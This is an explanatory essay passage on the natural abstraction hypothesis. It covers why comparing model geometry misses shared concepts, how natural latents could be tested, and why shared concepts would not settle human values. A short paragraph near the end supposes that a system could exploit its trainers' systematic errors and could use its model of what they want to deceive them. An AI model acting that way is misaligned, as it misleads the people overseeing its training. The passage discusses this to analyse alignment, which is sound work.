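Comparing geometry can also miss a concept that two models share perfectly. Suppose each model represents a picture by 100 independent features that vary equally. One feature in each model is whether the picture contains a dog, and the models always agree on it. The remaining 99 features in each model are unrelated to any feature in the other. With plenty of data, the CKA between the two models is only 0.01.

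Even if two models have identical distances between all their embeddings, those distances alone don't reveal which direction, if any, corresponds to "dog", because rotating the embeddings preserves every distance. To find out whether a network has the concept and what it uses the concept for, researchers need methods like the interchange interventions described for the adding machine.

A test for natural latents would have to measure mediation and redundancy. Suppose researchers suspect that a certain feature in a vision network means "dog". To test redundancy, they could cut each picture in half and check whether they can predict the feature's value from each half alone, which is fairly easy. To establish mediation, they would have to show that once they know the feature's value, the left half reveals nothing more about the right half. But it would reveal more, since the two halves usually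 have the same lighting, background and dog colour. The researchers would have to add those to the latent, or accept "dog" as a partial abstraction and measure how many bits it leaves unexplained.

Measuring those bits is the hard part, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the mutual information between two large pieces of a photograph. Nobody seems to have published a test of both conditions on a large trained network. Researchers could avoid much of the measurement difficulty by starting with small networks and simulated pictures, whose true probabilities they would know.

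### Why shared concepts would not settle human values

The hypothesis appeals to AI safety researchers partly because it raises the hope that a capable system will learn what people value just by learning to predict the world. Engineers would then only have to find the system's concept of human values and direct the system towards it. Wentworth has called this "alignment by default".

A 2021 introduction to Wentworth's work reported that he thought it about 70 percent likely that many kinds of predictive system would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Wentworth clarified that the 70 percent was his probability that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85 percent. He was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because they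 can differ widely between cultures. These figures were personal judgments made before any of the experiments on embeddings described here.

Two people can understand liberty and safety perfectly and still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. If an AI system had both concepts, we still wouldn't know how it would make that trade, or how it should. Sharing the concepts doesn't resolve the disagreement, though it does make it easier to state.

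A system can also represent a value without acting on it. A language model needs some concept of generosity to predict what either a generous person or a miser would do. To make a system pursue the right thing, engineers have to connect the concept to its decisions, usually by training it on examples that people have judged. If the judges make systematic mistakes, a system that learns to predict their judgments will do better in training than one that learns what they value. An accurate concept of what its trainers want could also help a system deceive them.

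The experiments also provide very little evidence about values. Most of them measured whether models group pictures and captions in similar ways, which is weak evidence about concepts that no photograph shows. Huh and colleagues ask, for example, how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Models learn about values mainly from human writing, so this is where shared training data best explains any agreement between them. Agreement that comes from shared data may be good enough for systems that continue to learn mostly from people, but it is less reassuring for systems that learn mainly from their own experience.
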